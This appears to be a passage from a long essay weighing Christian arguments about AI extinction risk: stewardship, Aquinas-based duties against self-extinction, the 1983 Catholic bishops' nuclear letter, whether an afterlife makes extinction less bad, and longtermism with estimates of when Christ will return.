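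Some Christians will feel that hedging against God's word in this way shows a lack of faith. But a believer can doubt whether she has understood God correctly without doubting that he keeps his promises. Even without such doubts, she could follow the example of Paul, who said he trusted God to do what the angel had told him, and still warned the soldiers that they could not be saved unless the sailors stayed on the ship.

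The table assumes that God would prevent extinction without loss of life, instead of saving only a remnant. It also leaves out catastrophes with survivors, which a promise of humanity's survival does not rule out. Suppose AI has a separate 10% chance of killing a billion people and leaving the rest alive. The expected toll is 100 million deaths, for believer and atheist alike. For an atheist who accepts these figures, extinction accounts for more than eight times as many expected deaths as the smaller catastrophe. For a believer who is 90% sure that God would prevent extinction, and who assumes he would do so without loss of life, the smaller catastrophe accounts for slightly more expected deaths than extinction. If she has to choose between a project that guards only against extinction and one that would also limit lesser disasters, she should lean further towards the second than the atheist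 would.

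## What do stewardship and dominion require?

Comparing AI safety with malaria prevention treats both as charity. Many believers would say that humanity's duty not to destroy itself is stricter than the duty of charity, because God has put people in charge of the earth and will ask them to account for it.

They base this on the first two chapters of the Bible. In Genesis 1:26–28, God makes human beings in his own image, tells them to fill the earth and subdue it, and gives them dominion over the other animals. The Hebrew verbs for subduing and having dominion are harsh, and elsewhere in the Bible they describe what kings and conquerors do. In Genesis 2:15, God puts Adam in the garden of Eden "to work it and keep it". The Hebrew verbs here can also mean to serve and to guard.

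In the seventeenth century Francis Bacon hoped that science would win back the power over nature that Adam had lost, and many later Christians also took dominion to mean mastery. In 1967 the historian Lynn White blamed this attitude for the ecological crisis. Christians replied that God had made people trustees of the earth, not its owners. According to Simmons, in *What Christian Environmental Ethics Can Learn from Stewardship’s Critics and Competitors*, this idea of stewardship became their main response to the crisis. They had not invented it for the purpose, since Calvin had written in his commentary on Genesis 2:15 that everyone should regard himself as God's steward. Mattera applies it to AI in The Christian Post, where he contrasts stewardship over creation with sovereignty, which belongs to God. (Many Muslims hold a similar view of human beings as God's deputies.)

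### Objections to stewardship

Simmons thinks two waves of criticism have thoroughly discredited stewardship among Christian ethicists. The University of Exeter's *Criticisms of stewardship* gives the main objections, many of them from a 1992 essay by the theologian Clare Palmer. Critics argue that the Bible never explicitly makes people stewards of creation. They also argue that the idea comes from societies where landowners left slaves to run their estates, and that it turns God into an absentee landlord. Palmer also thinks that evolutionary science refutes the belief that the earth needs human managers, and that stewardship encourages people to use nature even more.

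Her objection to managing the earth has little force against managing AI. Forests grew for hundreds of millions of years without human help, but AI systems exist only because people build them, and nobody else will look after them.

The image of God as an absentee landlord is a more serious problem for anyone who believes in providence, because a God who governs history has not gone away. But Jesus tells parables about servants whose master is absent. In Luke 12, a servant decides that his master will be a long time coming, beats the other servants and gets drunk, and the master returns without warning and punishes him. In that story, the master's absence is a reason for the servant to behave well, since nobody will put things right in the meantime.

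Palmer also complains that stewardship puts human beings at the centre. Some theologians prefer to start from Psalm 148, in which sea monsters, hail and fruit trees all praise God. On that view, creation could go on praising him after human beings died out, and many animals would be better off. A Christian who values all creatures equally therefore has less reason to fear extinction than one who thinks people are special. Bauckham keeps the idea of dominion but thinks that people exercise it through restraint as much as through intervention. For AI, this would mean that deciding not to build something can be as much an act of dominion as building it.

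### Three things wrong with self-extinction

Riedener takes a stricter argument from Aquinas that does not depend on calling people stewards. He finds three things wrong with self-extinction besides the killing itself, and thinks a Christian could accept any one of them without the others.

The first is that humanity would fail to do what God made it for. Aquinas thought people could learn part of God's law from the inclinations God gave them to stay alive, to have and raise children, and to know the truth about God. Not everyone has to have children, but humanity as a whole has a duty to continue. If people wiped themselves out, they would together fail in that duty permanently, and nobody would be left on earth to do anything else God wants people to do. Riedener calls this a total moral failure of the species.

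The failure would be total, but it is hard to call it a moral failure of the species, because nearly all the victims would be blameless. Wygnański's comparison of humanity to a believer who squanders his calling has the same problem. Riedener assumes that humanity can act as a single agent, which he admits is controversial.

His second consideration is pride, which Aquinas thought the gravest of sins because a proud person reaches for what belongs to God. The power to decide who lives and dies belongs to God alone. Riedener argues that if people built a technology they could not control and it killed everyone, they would have overestimated their mastery and made that decision for the whole species.

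This fits AI better than the first consideration does, and it does not depend on the disaster happening. An engineer who gambled with everyone's life would be guilty of pride even if the AI turned out to be harmless. He would be just as guilty if God had promised all along that humanity would survive, so even a believer who is certain of that promise has a reason to object to the gamble. (If the engineer knew that he might lose control, he did not overestimate his mastery, but he still claimed a right to decide whether other people lived.)

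The third consideration is that the universe would lose the part that God made in his image. Riedener contrasts Aquinas with utilitarians, who judge outcomes by how much happiness they contain. For a utilitarian, a world of flourishing societies is better than a world containing one lizard enjoying the sun, but only because it contains more happiness. For Aquinas, the two worlds differ in kind, because nothing in the second can know God. This is a reason to fear human extinction in particular. It adds nothing to the case against a disaster that leaves a few thousand survivors, since they would still bear God's image.

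Riedener limits his argument to cases in which no other intelligence takes humanity's place. He leaves open whether people who turned themselves into an AI would miss their natural end or perfect it, and whether a more perfect kind of reason would make the universe more valuable. This gap matters because in many of the scenarios researchers fear, the machine that kills everyone keeps running. The first two considerations still seem to apply in those scenarios, since humanity would have died out and the machine's makers would have acted with pride. The third depends on whether a machine could bear God's image. Aquinas would probably have denied that engineers could make one that did, because he thought that the image lies in the intellect and that God creates every human soul directly.

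### A duty that charity cannot discharge

Philosophers call giving to the poor a positive and imperfect duty, which means that people have some choice about whom to help and how much. Not killing is a negative and perfect duty, which leaves no such choice. Riedener argues that avoiding self-extinction is also a negative and perfect duty. A man who drives drunk can't make up for it by giving to a hospital, and a company that endangers everyone can't make up for it by paying for mosquito nets. Riedener also sees no sign that Aquinas, who lets people favour those close to them when they give, would let them discount deaths they cause in the distant future.

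Nobody at the AI companies intends to cause human extinction, and Aquinas thought that intentions matter. He is the source of the doctrine of double effect, which sometimes permits a person to cause harm that she foresees but does not intend. For example, a man may defend himself with force that kills his attacker if he intends only to save his own life. But the harm must be proportionate to the intended good and necessary to achieve it. Riedener says that a driver who speeds over a pedestrian crossing to be on time for a faculty meeting fails this test. He thinks that people who develop dangerous technologies without precautions fail it too, because safety research and political agreements would reduce the danger without reducing the benefits much.

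The loss may not always be small. If Amodei gets the slowdown he wants, people will also wait longer for whatever good AI can do. Suppose a superintelligence would prevent all of the roughly ten million cancer deaths each year. A year's delay would then lose ten million lives, about 0.12% of the world's population. The delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.12 percentage points, say from 10% to 9.8%. If it lowered the chance by less, double effect might permit the company to go ahead, provided there was no safer way to cure cancer.

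So Riedener's perfect duty still involves some weighing. A company may count the cures its own AI would bring, but not its donations to charity.

The perfect duty also limits what people may do to prevent extinction. If killing an innocent scientist would reduce the risk, utilitarians would presumably have to approve, but Aquinas held that some acts are evil whatever their results. Riedener thinks this makes little practical difference, since nobody needs to kill, lie or steal to do safety research or negotiate a treaty. The duty would still rule out acts that frightened people might consider, such as bombing a data centre with people inside. It would also forbid following Dupuy's advice to treat catastrophe as fated if that meant telling the public something one did not believe.

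### People who build nothing

Most believers will never train an AI, and a nurse who has nothing to do with the industry already fulfils the strict duty not to kill through carelessness. That duty limits what engineers, executives and investors may do, and perhaps also officials who approve their work. For the nurse, working against extinction means stopping other people from doing harm. This is a positive duty, like rescuing a stranger, and she has to weigh it against all the other good she could do. Riedener concludes that Christians have strong reasons to give money, do research and campaign, but this does not follow from his argument, which addresses only what humanity ought to do as a whole.

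This largely answers the question about the poor. Riedener says that Christians should reduce the risk of extinction even if it leaves them considerably less to spend on charity. That is right for a company, which can fulfil its duty by not building the dangerous machine, which takes no food from anyone. But the nurse has to choose between giving to AI safety and giving to the hungry, and Riedener's argument does not show that she must choose AI safety.

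Poorer countries may also lose something if rich ones turn against AI. DeLashmutt (2026), in *The AI ethics debate looks different from Manila*, argues that the fears common in Europe and North America are justified, but that resisting AI can be a luxury institutions with fewer resources don't have. This is a good reason not to deprive them of the AI they already use, but a much weaker reason to build a superintelligence, which could kill people in Manila as easily as in San Francisco.

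The duty also can't cover every conceivable risk, or nobody could do anything. Aquinas wrote that bad consequences do not make an action worse if they follow only by accident and seldom. Riedener objects that it is wrong to throw stones off a cliff even if they would kill someone below only 5% of the time. He thinks a modern Thomist should multiply the harm by its probability. By that method, a one in a billion chance of killing 8.3 billion people counts as about eight deaths, and the benefits of a useful technology could easily outweigh that.

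But Riedener also counts people who would never be born. He imagines humanity surviving for another billion years, with ten billion people alive at a time, each living for a century. That makes 100 million billion future people, and a one in a billion chance of losing them all counts as a hundred million deaths. Hardly any technology would pass that test. Riedener suspects that Christian charity is more about making people happy than about bringing more happy people into existence, and a Christian who agrees might give the unborn much less weight. How much weight they get may not matter for AI, because even a hundredth of Hubinger's figure means millions of expected deaths among people already alive.

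### The servant who buried his talent

Stewardship can also be a reason to build AI. In another of Jesus's parables (Matthew 25:14–30), a master leaves three servants in charge of large sums of money. Two of them trade with the money and double it. The third is afraid and buries his, and the master throws him out. If God has given people the ability to make machines that relieve suffering, perhaps those who refuse to make them are behaving like the third servant.

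Several Christians have made similar arguments. In 2025 Isaac Willour, who campaigns against political bias in large companies, wrote in WORLD's *A reflexive fear of AI doesn't serve Christ* that the command to exercise dominion points to the rightful use of AI, such as translating the Bible and fighting human trafficking. According to RealClearBooks' *AI and the Cultural Mandate* (2026), Adam brought order to creation by naming the animals, but people have since given up much of their responsibility to technocrats. The article opposes handing more decisions to machines, but presents AI as a tool people could use to regain control.

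Others emphasise who builds AI. In *AI Is an evangelistic opportunity but Christians must shape its future*, Laryea reports that leaders at a London conference in July 2026 said Christians must shape AI before people with "very different values" do. Steele Billings, president of Gloo AI, likewise says in Christian Daily International's *Abundance or dystopia?* that "we are called to shape it". In *Catholic AI leader likes new tech's chances to serve evangelization* (Shiner, 2026), the head of a Catholic AI company predicts that AI could be one of the greatest means in history of spreading the faith.

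The last two men run businesses that depend on Christians using AI. That doesn't make them wrong, but *Stewardship as an Environmental and Economic Ethic*, in Christian Scholar's Review, usefully warns that stewardship is a powerless idea if it only makes the ordinary pursuit of profit sound Christian.

Most of the benefits these writers describe do not require superintelligence. The Gospel Coalition reports that existing AI tools have cut the time it takes to translate scripture by as much as 75–80%, and that AI helps doctors detect disease earlier. Nobody would lose these benefits if the leading companies stopped making their systems more powerful. Willour says the only people who truly want to stop work such as the fight against trafficking are the criminals it threatens. He may be right, but someone can support that work and still want to halt the development of more dangerous AI.

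The argument that Christians should shape AI is good if they can make it safer. Gloo has developed a benchmark for how far AI contributes to people's well-being, which may be worth knowing, but an AI could give excellent advice about marriage and still be impossible to control. The Future of Life Institute's *AI and the Protestant Vision of Spirituality, Work and Technology* treats AI as a gift from God to use well, like the shovel and the scythe, but acknowledges that it is not quite like older tools.

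The case for building more powerful AI is stronger when waiting would lead to deaths. TORCH, a humanities research centre at Oxford, quotes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's claim that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". A Christian who takes seriously Jesus's command to heal the sick might agree, though Andreessen was not arguing from the Bible. Any delay may well lead to some deaths but, as the cancer example shows, it could also prevent many more.

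The parable does not support gambling with everyone's life either. The servants traded with money their master had given them for the purpose, and nobody would have died if they had lost it. Trustees today also have to invest what they hold, but a trustee who bet a family's whole inheritance on a horse would breach his duty even if the horse was the favourite.

### From Genesis to a test ban

In *The Challenge of Peace* (1983), the National Conference of Catholic Bishops in the United States turned a duty of this kind into recommendations for governments. The bishops described their generation as the first since Genesis with the power to threaten the created order. They had consulted both protesters against American nuclear strategy and people who had been responsible for it. According to the Jesuit magazine *America*, the letter grew from 66 to 150 pages as they revised it, and they approved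 it by 238 votes to 9.

The bishops distinguished principles that bind all Catholics from their own judgments about policy, on which Catholics could disagree. Under these principles, it is always wrong to kill innocent civilians intentionally, so nobody may use nuclear weapons to destroy cities, even in retaliation. The harm must also be in proportion to the good. Applying these principles, the bishops saw no situation that would justify starting a nuclear war, and they urged NATO to adopt a policy of never using nuclear weapons first. They accepted nuclear deterrence only as a temporary measure while governments worked towards disarmament. They also called for both superpowers to agree to a verifiable halt to new nuclear weapons, deep cuts in existing ones and a complete ban on tests.

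Governments took only some of this advice. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to deep cuts a few years later, though Mikhail Gorbachev probably had much more to do with that than the bishops. The United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and in 1999 its Senate rejected a treaty banning nuclear tests.

A church writing a similar letter about AI would have to rely mainly on proportion, because the bishops' firmest principle concerns intentional killing, and AI companies do not intend to kill anyone. The bishops counted the danger of accidents and miscalculation against the arms race, and said that even one serious mistake with nuclear weapons would be too many. The same could be true of a superintelligence. But whether a particular AI project is too dangerous for the good it might do is a factual judgment, and the bishops let Catholics differ on judgments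 of that kind.

The bishops' treatment of deterrence is more useful, because deterrence resembles the case of a company that says it must stay in the AI race to keep a less careful rival from winning. By their standard, that excuse would hold only temporarily, and only if the company was seriously trying to get everyone to stop. Amodei's call for the whole industry to slow down partly meets that condition.

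The bishops also thought that citizens share the duty. They wrote as citizens of the first country to build atomic weapons and the only one to have used them, and concluded that Americans had a grave responsibility to help humanity choose survival. Most of the leading AI companies are American too. The nurse may never work in AI, but if she lives in Ohio she can vote for people with the power to regulate those companies, which a nurse in Manila cannot do.

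## Does life after death make extinction less bad?

The nurse in Ohio has many other issues to vote on, and how much weight she should give to extinction depends on how bad it would be. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known secular answer in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see the biggest difference between peace and the first war. Parfit believed the difference between the two wars was very much greater, although with today's population the first would kill 8.2 billion people and the second only 83 million more.

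His reason was the length of the future. The earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is a few thousand years old. If we compare that whole history to a day, less than a second has passed. Utilitarians would mourn the happiness that extinction prevents. People who care more about art, science and justice would mourn the achievements, since the greatest ones probably lie ahead. (Parfit expected the most progress in non-religious ethics, which he thought belief in God had held back, so a believer may prefer another example.)

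Most people do not think this way without prompting. On Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, Schubert describes a study in which he and two colleagues asked the public a similar question, in which the lesser catastrophe killed 80% of people. Most participants did not find extinction uniquely bad. More did when asked to consider the long-term consequences, and most did when survival would have led to a utopia.

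Christians expect something better than a utopia, whether or not AI kills everyone first. Brennan argues in *Christians and effective altruism* that extinction would destroy all value for secular people but matters less to Christians, because they believe a world of "literally infinite goodness" will follow this one.

Brennan is right about how much would be left after extinction, but much could still be lost. If the world to come will arrive as surely after a short history as after a long one, an AI that killed everyone would not be its cause. The loss would be whatever the rest of history would have added.

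### The dead and the never born

Belief in an afterlife can make the deaths themselves either less bad or much worse. Paul told the Philippians that dying would be gain for him, because he would be with Christ. But if death ends a person's chance to repent, someone who dies unrepentant loses far more than the remaining years of earthly life that an atheist would count.

People who are never born are in a different position. In a talk to effective altruists, Parfit imagined that everyone chose to live for a thousand years in a way that left them unable to have children. Nobody would die early, but human history would end with them. A Christian can add that all of these people go to heaven. Even then, the generations who would have followed get neither this life nor the next, because on the usual Christian view God creates each soul for a particular body. (Latter-day Saints believe that spirits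 exist before birth and need bodies to progress, so for them extinction might leave somebody waiting.)

Some philosophers deny that this is a loss, since nobody exists to miss anything. Anyone who agrees should also reject Parfit's view of the two wars, whether or not they believe in God. A believer who thinks God has fixed the number of the saved will trust that everyone God wants to exist will exist. For everyone else, the size of the loss depends on what happens to people after they die.

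### What another century would add

Christians hold three main views about what happens to people who die unsaved. Universalists believe that God will eventually save everyone. Annihilationists believe that the unsaved cease to exist. The third view, which most churches have taught for most of their history, is that the unsaved suffer forever.

About 130 million babies are born each year, so another century at that rate would add 13 billion people. The table shows what would happen to them if, on the second and third views, God saved only a third, roughly the share of the world's population that is Christian.

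| Fate of the lost | Extra people in heaven | Other extra people |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is lost | 13 billion | None |
| They cease to exist | 4.3 billion | 8.7 billion who have only an earthly life |
| They suffer forever | 4.3 billion | 8.7 billion in hell |

If universalists are right, Brennan's reasoning leads to the opposite conclusion. Each person who was never born because of extinction would miss an everlasting life as well as seventy or eighty years on earth, so the last 1% would matter even more than Parfit thought.

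Blake Hereth, a universalist, doubts that more people in heaven would always be better. In *Heavenly Overpopulation*, Hereth (2024) suggests that heaven might have limited room or goods, and that having children may be like bringing extra guests to a party without asking the host. An all-powerful God could make more room, but Hereth replies that this doesn't prove God will. The argument is ingenious but not very worrying, because God told people to multiply and would be a poor host if he had prepared too little for them.

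On the annihilationist view, a longer history is still good. The philosopher Eric Sampson points out that a person who is annihilated loses an infinite amount of value (Sampson, in *Effective Altruism, Disaster Prevention, and the Possibility of Hell*). That is true compared with going to heaven, but compared with never being born, she has gained an earthly life, which most people are glad to have had. The exceptions would be people whose lives were miserable, or whom God punished severely before destroying them.

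If the lost suffer forever, the result depends on how many there are and how much they suffer. Suppose a year in hell is as bad as a year in heaven is good. Then another century does more good than harm only if God saves more than half of the people born in it. If a year in hell is ten times as bad, he has to save more than ten in every eleven. On either assumption, if he saves only a third, extinction next year would be better than another century of births.

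The problem is even worse for someone who thinks that heaven would be no better with twenty billion people than with ten billion, but that each extra person in hell makes things worse. Parfit examined a similar view about life on earth, in which happiness stops adding value once there is enough of it at one time, but the badness of wretched lives has no limit. On this view, a large enough population would be worse than nobody at all, even if only one life in ten billion was wretched. He rejected the view because it implied that the same lives would be very good if lived in different centuries but very bad if lived all at once. In the next world everyone exists at once, so spreading births over a longer history would not help.

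### Would it be better to have no children?

The philosopher Kenneth Himma (2016) drew a similar conclusion about parents in *The Ethics Of Subjecting a Child to the Risk of Eternal Torment*. He argues from the principle that it is wrong to conceive a child who will very probably suffer some severe harm for as long as she exists. For example, if God warned a couple that any child they conceived in the next two weeks would be kidnapped and tortured to death, they ought to wait. If hell is eternal torment and only Christians escape it, having children looks wrong too, because two-thirds of the world's people are not Christians.

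Himma doesn't want people to stop having children. He thinks that Christians should give up either the belief in eternal torment or the belief that only Christians are saved, because both make God look "arbitrary, cruel, and barbaric".

The theologian Shawn Bawulski objected that people go to hell for their sins, not for having been born. Himma answers that it would still be wrong to conceive a child you knew would commit crimes and deservedly spend most of his life in a terrible prison. Bawulski also argued that the principle would forbid God to create anyone he knew would be lost. Himma replies that different moral rules may apply to God. It is odd for him to rely on this, since he later calls these doctrines cruel.

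Bawulski's point about probability is a stronger objection. Devout parents who raise their children in the faith can expect much better odds than one in three. Himma cites a finding that about 82% of adolescents with religious parents come to share their commitment, and says this is about the chance of surviving a round of Russian roulette. He argues that nobody should play that for any prize, and that "Heavenly Roulette" is worse. But he thereby concedes that the odds matter, and a Christian who expects God to be merciful to people of other faiths, or of none, will think the odds are much better than 82%.

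In *Be Fruitful, but Do Not Multiply*, Nathaniel Stagg (2025) tries to make the argument against having children independent of the odds. He uses a rule called maximin, under which people should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He gives a child in heaven a value of 1,000, a child in hell −1,000, and the disappointment of having no children −10. Since −10 is better than −1,000, a couple following the rule should have no children, however small the chance of hell.

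Stagg applies maximin only where one outcome is extremely bad and nobody knows the probabilities. Even so, the rule ignores too much, since it would require a couple who were 99.9% sure that God saves everyone to stay childless. Maximin doesn't give anyone a reason to welcome extinction either, because the worst result of letting AI kill everyone is also that people go to hell, including some who might have repented the following year.

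Stagg considers a reply from followers of Aquinas, who hold that existing is good in itself, so even a soul in hell is better off than one that never existed. He thinks a damned person offered annihilation would be rational to accept it. Jesus's remark that it would have been better for Judas not to have been born seems to support Stagg. Aquinas quoted that verse and accepted that, as a release from misery, not existing would be better for the damned.

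So believers who think that most people will suffer forever can't easily avoid concluding that fewer births would be better. They can hope, as postmillennialists do, that a larger share of later generations will be saved. They can also agree with Himma that a doctrine with this consequence is probably false.

### Sums with infinity in them

Multiplying outcomes by their probabilities no longer works if heaven and hell last forever. Sampson imagines two lottery tickets, one with a 1 in 10,000 chance of infinite bliss and the other with a 1 in 3 chance. Any fraction of infinity is still infinity, so both tickets have the same expected value, yet nobody would be indifferent between them.

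Other sums are undefined. If a longer history would put billions of people in heaven and billions in hell, its value is infinity minus infinity, which has no answer. Finite harms also make no difference to an infinite total, so the total would be the same whether AI killed a billion people or nobody.

Standard decision theory rules out infinite values by assumption. It assumes that if one prize is better than a second, and the second better than a third, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. If the best prize is infinite bliss and the worst is a day of torture, no such gamble exists, because even a tiny chance of bliss would outweigh any finite prize. Stagg uses finite numbers in his argument partly for this reason.

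Some comparisons are still possible. Sampson's rule is to choose the more likely of two equal prizes. It is also reasonable to call one outcome better than another if it contains all the same people, equally well off, and some additional happy ones. On that principle, if God saves everyone, a longer history is better than a shorter one, even though both contain infinite happiness.

A believer can also compare the two histories at each date in the next world, by counting how many more people would be in heaven, and how many more in hell, because history had lasted another century. This lets her account for her uncertainty about who will be saved. Suppose she thinks that either everyone is saved or two-thirds suffer forever, and that hell is as bad as heaven is good. The extra century then adds the equivalent of 13 billion happy people on the first view and subtracts 4.3 billion on the second.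 She should want history to continue if she is more than 25% confident that everyone is saved. If hell is ten times as bad as heaven is good, she needs to be more than 86% confident.

These figures are only as reliable as her guesses about hell, and they assume that time passes in the next world. The method also gives finite harms almost no weight, because any effect on who is saved lasts forever. Sampson concludes that effective altruists should consider paying for missionaries. One reader replied that preaching the wrong religion might send more people to hell, so the option that seems more likely to save people may also carry an infinite risk. Brennan notes that Christians cannot let the danger of hell outweigh all suffering in this life, because the Bible commands them to help the poor as well as to evangelise.

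### Reasons that are not about totals

If heaven made up for death, killing a saint would not harm her. *The Afterlife Dilemma* (2022, Journal of Controversial Ideas) raises a similar puzzle for Christian opponents of abortion who believe that embryos go to heaven when they die. Christians can answer, as Aquinas would, that only God may decide who lives and dies. If God then gives the victim eternal happiness, the credit belongs to God, and the killer is not excused.

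The Bible also treats earthly life as more than a wait for the next one. Jesus wept at the tomb of Lazarus even though he was about to bring him back to life. He also taught that people will not marry after the resurrection, so if new families are good, they have to begin in this life. Paul thought death would be gain, but he told the Philippians that he would stay alive because they needed him.

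Another reason extinction would still be bad is that people might not have time to repent. In the Anglican Book of Common Prayer, worshippers ask God to deliver them from sudden death, and an AI that released a lethal disease might give billions of people very little warning. This matters most to Christians who think death ends the chance to repent, and least to universalists, who think God will go on calling people after they die.

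These reasons count heavily against killing 8.2 billion people but don't show that killing the last 83 million would be worse. God's command to be fruitful may show this. He gives it in Genesis 1:28 and repeats it to Noah's family in Genesis 9:7, when only eight people are left alive. One could object that people have now fulfilled the command by filling the earth. But Isaiah 45:18 says that God made the earth to be inhabited, and early rabbis used the verse to argue that people have a duty to have children. Killing the last 83 million would leave the earth uninhabited, which killing the other 8.2 billion would not. Riedener's argument that humanity would fail to do what God made it for depends on the same difference.

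### Projects that need a future

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who does not believe in life after death, thinks that people depend on future generations more than they realise. In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) asks readers to imagine that they will live to a normal age but that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after they die. He expects that many would lose interest in what they were doing. Cancer research would seem pointless, because a cure may take decades and would help hardly anyone even if it came sooner. He thinks much the same would happen if people could no longer have children, although nobody would then die early.

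Millions of people who expect no life after death still live full and busy lives. Scheffler infers that, in one respect, the survival of strangers matters more to them than their own. He admits that this is a conjecture about how people would react, and the philosopher Harry Frankfurt doubted that it would hold for things people value for their own sake, such as music or friendship.

Scheffler allows that believers might react differently to the prospect of extinction, since they expect themselves and others to live on after death. But they too would probably stop looking for a cure for cancer. A Bible translator whose work would take thirty years might stop, while a nun who prays for the dying would have as much reason as ever to continue. So a believer can share part of Scheffler's reason for wanting humanity to survive without thinking that her life would be meaningless if it didn't.

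He also warns that belief in a personal afterlife may make people too ready to accept the end of life on earth and make preventing it seem less urgent. There is a little evidence for this. In research by the psychologist Uri Lifshin, reported by PsyPost, participants who believed in an immortal soul were less resistant to end-of-the-world scenarios than those who didn't.

People can be less resistant to such a scenario without thinking it would be less bad. A believer might accept a frightening forecast more calmly and still do more to prevent the disaster. A better test would be to ask people with different beliefs about heaven and hell to make Parfit's comparison. Another study covered by PsyPost found that some religious Americans view the apocalypse more positively than nonreligious people do, seeing it as a necessary step towards something better, but that kind of apocalypse is very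 different from a disease released by an AI.

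## Should religious believers be longtermists?

Longtermism is the view that making the far future go well is a major moral priority today. People can worry about AI without being longtermists, since Hubinger's warning is about the next decade and people already alive. But longtermists also count everyone who might live later, which could make preventing extinction more important than anything else. Believers have reasons to hesitate, because God may have guaranteed that humanity will survive, and may end history before most of those later people are born.

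### Christians who want to do the most good

EA for Christians is an international community that studies how effective altruism relates to Christian faith. Its leader, Bauman, also runs Christians for Impact, a charity that offers careers advice, a job board and guides to ten problems, including poverty, missions, animal cruelty and AI. The charity's *For Such a Time as This*, named after Mordecai's appeal to Esther, advertised an event in San Francisco in autumn 2026 for Christians who want to use their careers, money and influence to make AI safer.

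*AI Risk* (2025), which sets out the position of the charity Christians for Impact, holds that developers must answer to God for what they make. It condemns people who race ahead because they want to be the world's saviour or to become immortal before they die. It answers Christians who think God would not allow an AI catastrophe by saying that he allowed the world wars and the Spanish flu, and that even a disaster cut short by Christ's return would be a kind of doomsday. This is a good case for working on AI risk, but it doesn't require longtermism, since most of the harms would fall on people now living or their children.

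Roser and colleagues make the longtermist case in *All the Lives You Can Change*, published in April 2026, though most of the book is about giving money well. It advises Christians to compare causes by how much is at stake, how few people already work on them and how much difference extra effort would make. It also covers careers, voting and evangelism. According to the reading schedule in *Book Club*, the first chapter starts from the parable of the Good Samaritan and extends moral concern to distant people, animals and future generations.

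Brennan quotes much of the longtermist part of *Christians and effective altruism*, in which Roser and his co-authors argue that a great many people may live in the future and that we tend to give them too little weight. They recommend investing in institutions and policies that will benefit later generations. Some Christians think such work is futile because God will replace this world. Roser and his co-authors reply with N. T. Wright's view that the new creation will fulfil people's efforts to build a better world rather than discard them.

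Brennan rightly objects that malaria and factory farms won't exist in the new creation either, so Wright's view supports buying mosquito nets as much as preventing wars between great powers. Wright gives Christians a reason not to dismiss long-term work, but no reason to prefer it to near-term work.

### If Christ might return tomorrow

The YouTube channel Apologetics Squared takes up a more difficult objection in a video sponsored by Christians for Impact. At the present birth rate, about 130 billion people will be born in the next thousand years, which is more than have ever lived. But if Christ returns next year, hardly any of them will exist, and Christians who spent their money on them will have neglected people who were already alive.

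The presenter compares this to a computer game in which players can either spend their gold or invest it. When the game warned that only five turns were left, the best strategy was to spend everything. Jesus gave his followers no such warning and told them he would come at an hour they did not expect, so Christians who spent everything on the present would be acting as if they knew when he was coming. The presenter thinks that parables such as the thief in the night are about being spiritually ready, which is compatible with paying to deflect an asteroid. Medieval Christians prayed for Christ's return and also began cathedrals they would not live to see finished.

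All this is a persuasive case against spending everything on the present, but few Christians propose that. How much they should set aside for the future depends on how long history is likely to continue. The video gives an estimate, though the presenter admits it is speculative and included it partly for fun.

### Where the year 4000 comes from

According to the video, if Jesus might return at any moment, he is as likely to return after about AD 4000 as before it.

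To derive the date, suppose that the chance of his return is the same every year but unknown. Before looking at history, we treat every value from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. If the yearly chance is *p*, the probability that *T* years pass without his return is (1 − *p*)^*T*. The average of this over all values of *p* is 1/(*T* + 1). For a wait that lasts *t* years longer, the average is 1/(*T* + *t* + 1). Dividing the second average by the first gives the probability that someone who has already waited *T* years will wait at least *t* more, which is almost exactly *T*/(*T* + *t*).

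This equals one half when *t* equals *T*, so the median further wait is as long as the wait so far. Christians have waited about 2,000 years, so the median date is about AD 4000.

The presenter reaches the same date more informally, by asking how much of the wait for Christ's return is over. If he returned in two years, 99.9% of the wait would already have passed, and if he returned in two million years, only 0.1% would have. Either would be surprising, and the least surprising answer is that the wait is half over. In 1993 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott used similar reasoning to estimate how long the human species will last.

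The video's other argument compares track records. Alice thinks Christ might return in any year. Bob, a postmillennialist, thinks Christ will not return until the gospel has transformed the world. If someone had asked them every year for 2,000 years whether Christ would return that year, Alice would have said "maybe" each time, and Bob would have correctly said no.

How badly this counts against Alice depends on what she means by "maybe". If she means a 1% chance each year, the probability of a 2,000-year wait was 0.99^2000, or about two in a billion. If she means 0.05%, it was 0.9995^2000, or about 37%. Someone who began by thinking these two yearly chances equally likely should now favour 0.05% over 1% by about 200 million to one. But if Alice means 0.05%, the wait is only weak evidence for Bob's view over hers. Someone who began by thinking them equally likely to be right should now be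 about 73% confident in Bob's view.

The table compares the formula with a fixed yearly chance of 0.05%.

| Years from now | Chance that Christ has returned, if the yearly chance is unknown | Chance that he has returned, if it is 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 4.8% | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 33% | 39% |
| 2,000 | 50% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 83% | 99.3% |

On either method, a Christian considering a project whose benefits will come in a century should reduce its value by only about 5% to allow for Christ's return. The two methods differ much more about the distant future. The formula gives a one in 500,000 chance that history lasts the billion years for which the earth should stay habitable. Ignoring anything after that, it gives an expected future of about 26,000 years, or some 3.4 trillion more births at the present rate. A fixed chance of 0.05% a year gives only 2,000 years, or 260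 billion births. A secular longtermist who counted on the full billion years would expect 130 million billion births. So a Christian who accepts either method still has many future people to care about, but at least tens of thousands of times fewer than some longtermists imagine.

### What the calculation leaves out

The argument depends mostly on the assumption that the chance of the promised end coming is the same every year. Many Christians think that certain things must happen first, such as the spread of the gospel to every nation. If they are right, the chance was zero for centuries and may be rising now, so we can infer little about the next hundred years from the long wait so far.

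The starting point matters too. Some premillennialists think that the founding of Israel in 1948 began the last stage of history. If they applied the formula to the 78 years since then, they would get a median date of 2104.

The calculation also starts by treating every yearly chance as equally plausible, so 90% is as likely as 0.05%. Someone who initially gave more weight to very small chances would expect a longer wait.

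It also leaves out what is happening in the world. Suppose a Christian accepts Hubinger's 10% estimate and agrees with McLaughlin that Christ will return to living people. If she thinks God would usually stop such a disaster by sending Christ back, the probability she gives to Christ returning this decade should be closer to 10% than to the 0.5% that would suit an ordinary decade.

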